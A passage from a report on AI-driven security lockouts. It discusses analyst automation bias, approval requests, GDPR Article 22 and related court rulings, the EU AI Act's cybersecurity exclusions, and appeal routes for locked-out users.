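Neither result comes from a security team, and students may behave differently from experienced analysts. In the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues, people recognised false alarms better than any trained defence, but they were choosing their own responses for two hours, not approving a machine's proposals all day. The Australian guidance lists overreliance and "oversight fatigue" as risks and suggests asking vendors how they prevent automation bias, but gives no measurements. It is therefore uncertain how well analysts judge containment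 requests from an AI agent.

An analyst who approves everything catches no false alarms, so by the earlier calculation any wait for her approval is a loss. *Assume autonomy* calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability". An analyst who habitually rejects too many actions lets attackers continue.

SecODD's intervention probability would not detect approval that is only a formality. It measures whether a qualified person can override the agent in time, so an analyst who clicks "approve" within ten seconds would score very well. A company could measure judgement by adding test cases to the queue. If the analyst approved isolation for all 20 false alarms inserted in a month, the company would know that her approval was a formality. She would have to be unaware of which cases were tests, and the system would have to block the resulting isolations.

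A company can also send analysts fewer and better approval requests. An analyst who receives 289 requests a day has under two minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, even if she does nothing else. If the defence handles single laptops on its own and refers only servers, administrators and unusually large groups, she may have time to look at the evidence. Each request should include any evidence the agent found for an innocent explanation, so that she has a basis for disagreeing with the agent. Slankamenac similarly prefers people to use their judgement on policies, thresholds and important decisions.

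### Automated lockouts under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" that person. The article does not mention security lockouts. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a decision can meet the test if it significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged or permanent impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Their examples include decisions about people's finances, health care, jobs and education.

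A ten-second login challenge almost certainly falls below this standard, and an hour without a work mailbox probably does too. Keeping a bank account blocked while the rent is due is much more likely to meet it, as is suspending an account that someone uses to earn a living. Whether an action meets the standard can depend on how long it lasts and what the account is for, so a minor interruption may become legally significant if nobody reviews it.

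Even then, Article 22 permits a fully automated lockout if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and the security of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the affected person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. The company can provide all three after the lockout, so the defence can still act quickly. If none of the exceptions applies, a person needs to make the decision.

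The guidelines require that person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and a token gesture is not enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. If an analyst approves every suspension without reading it, the approval step may therefore delay the defence while Article 22 still applies.

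The company that calculates a risk score may have obligations too. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an identity provider might itself be making an automated decision if its "high risk" rating leads customers to block people automatically. It is uncertain whether courts would extend the ruling from credit to login risk.

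The law is also changing. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions of this kind if people can contest them and get a human review, with tighter limits for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR, so a company should check which version is in force.

The EU's AI Act places few extra duties on this kind of defence. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including many that identify people by their faces or other biometric features. The Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be, so comparing a user's face with the one on file at login is not high-risk on that ground. Its preamble states the same exception for biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity. The Act also classes safety components of critical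 infrastructure as high-risk, but the preamble states that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

These exclusions depend on the system's purpose. Suppose a firm builds a score from employees' working hours, file access and typing patterns to detect stolen accounts. If managers then use the score to evaluate employees, the system could fall under the Act's high-risk category for monitoring workers. The firm would then need, among other things, human overseers who know about automation bias. A security team that wants to stay within the exclusions should keep its scores out of personnel decisions.

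### Appeals for people locked out

A right to contest a lockout is of little use if the appeal form requires a login. A locked-out user needs a phone number, office or web page that works without her account and reaches someone who can restore access. Intruders will try the same route, since account recovery is already a common way around strong logins. The person handling the appeal therefore has to check identity by a method at least as strong as the one the defence system treated as unreliable.

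Under EU payment law, a bank may block a card for security reasons if the contract allows it. The bank must tell the customer and explain why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless the explanation would compromise security or another law forbids it. It must unblock or replace the card once the reason no longer applies. A company can follow this model by giving the user a plain reason, such as a login from a new network, without revealing the score or the threshold.

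Other legal routes are slower or may not apply. Someone who believes an automated lockout broke the GDPR can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but neither is likely to help her before the next payday. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to offer a free complaints process when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms, and it bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. A lockout for a suspected takeover may fall outside that process, because the platform is not accusing the account's owner of anything.

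An organisation can set a deadline for reviewing appeals based on what the user stands to lose. Someone locked out of a photo archive may be able to wait a day, but a care worker waiting for shifts may need an answer in minutes. If the reviewer cannot decide in time, they can restore part of the access. For example, a bank could let a customer pay her usual rent to her usual landlord but block payments to new recipients until it has confirmed her identity. An intruder would gain almost nothing from the rent payment, and a genuine customer would not risk losing her home over unpaid rent.
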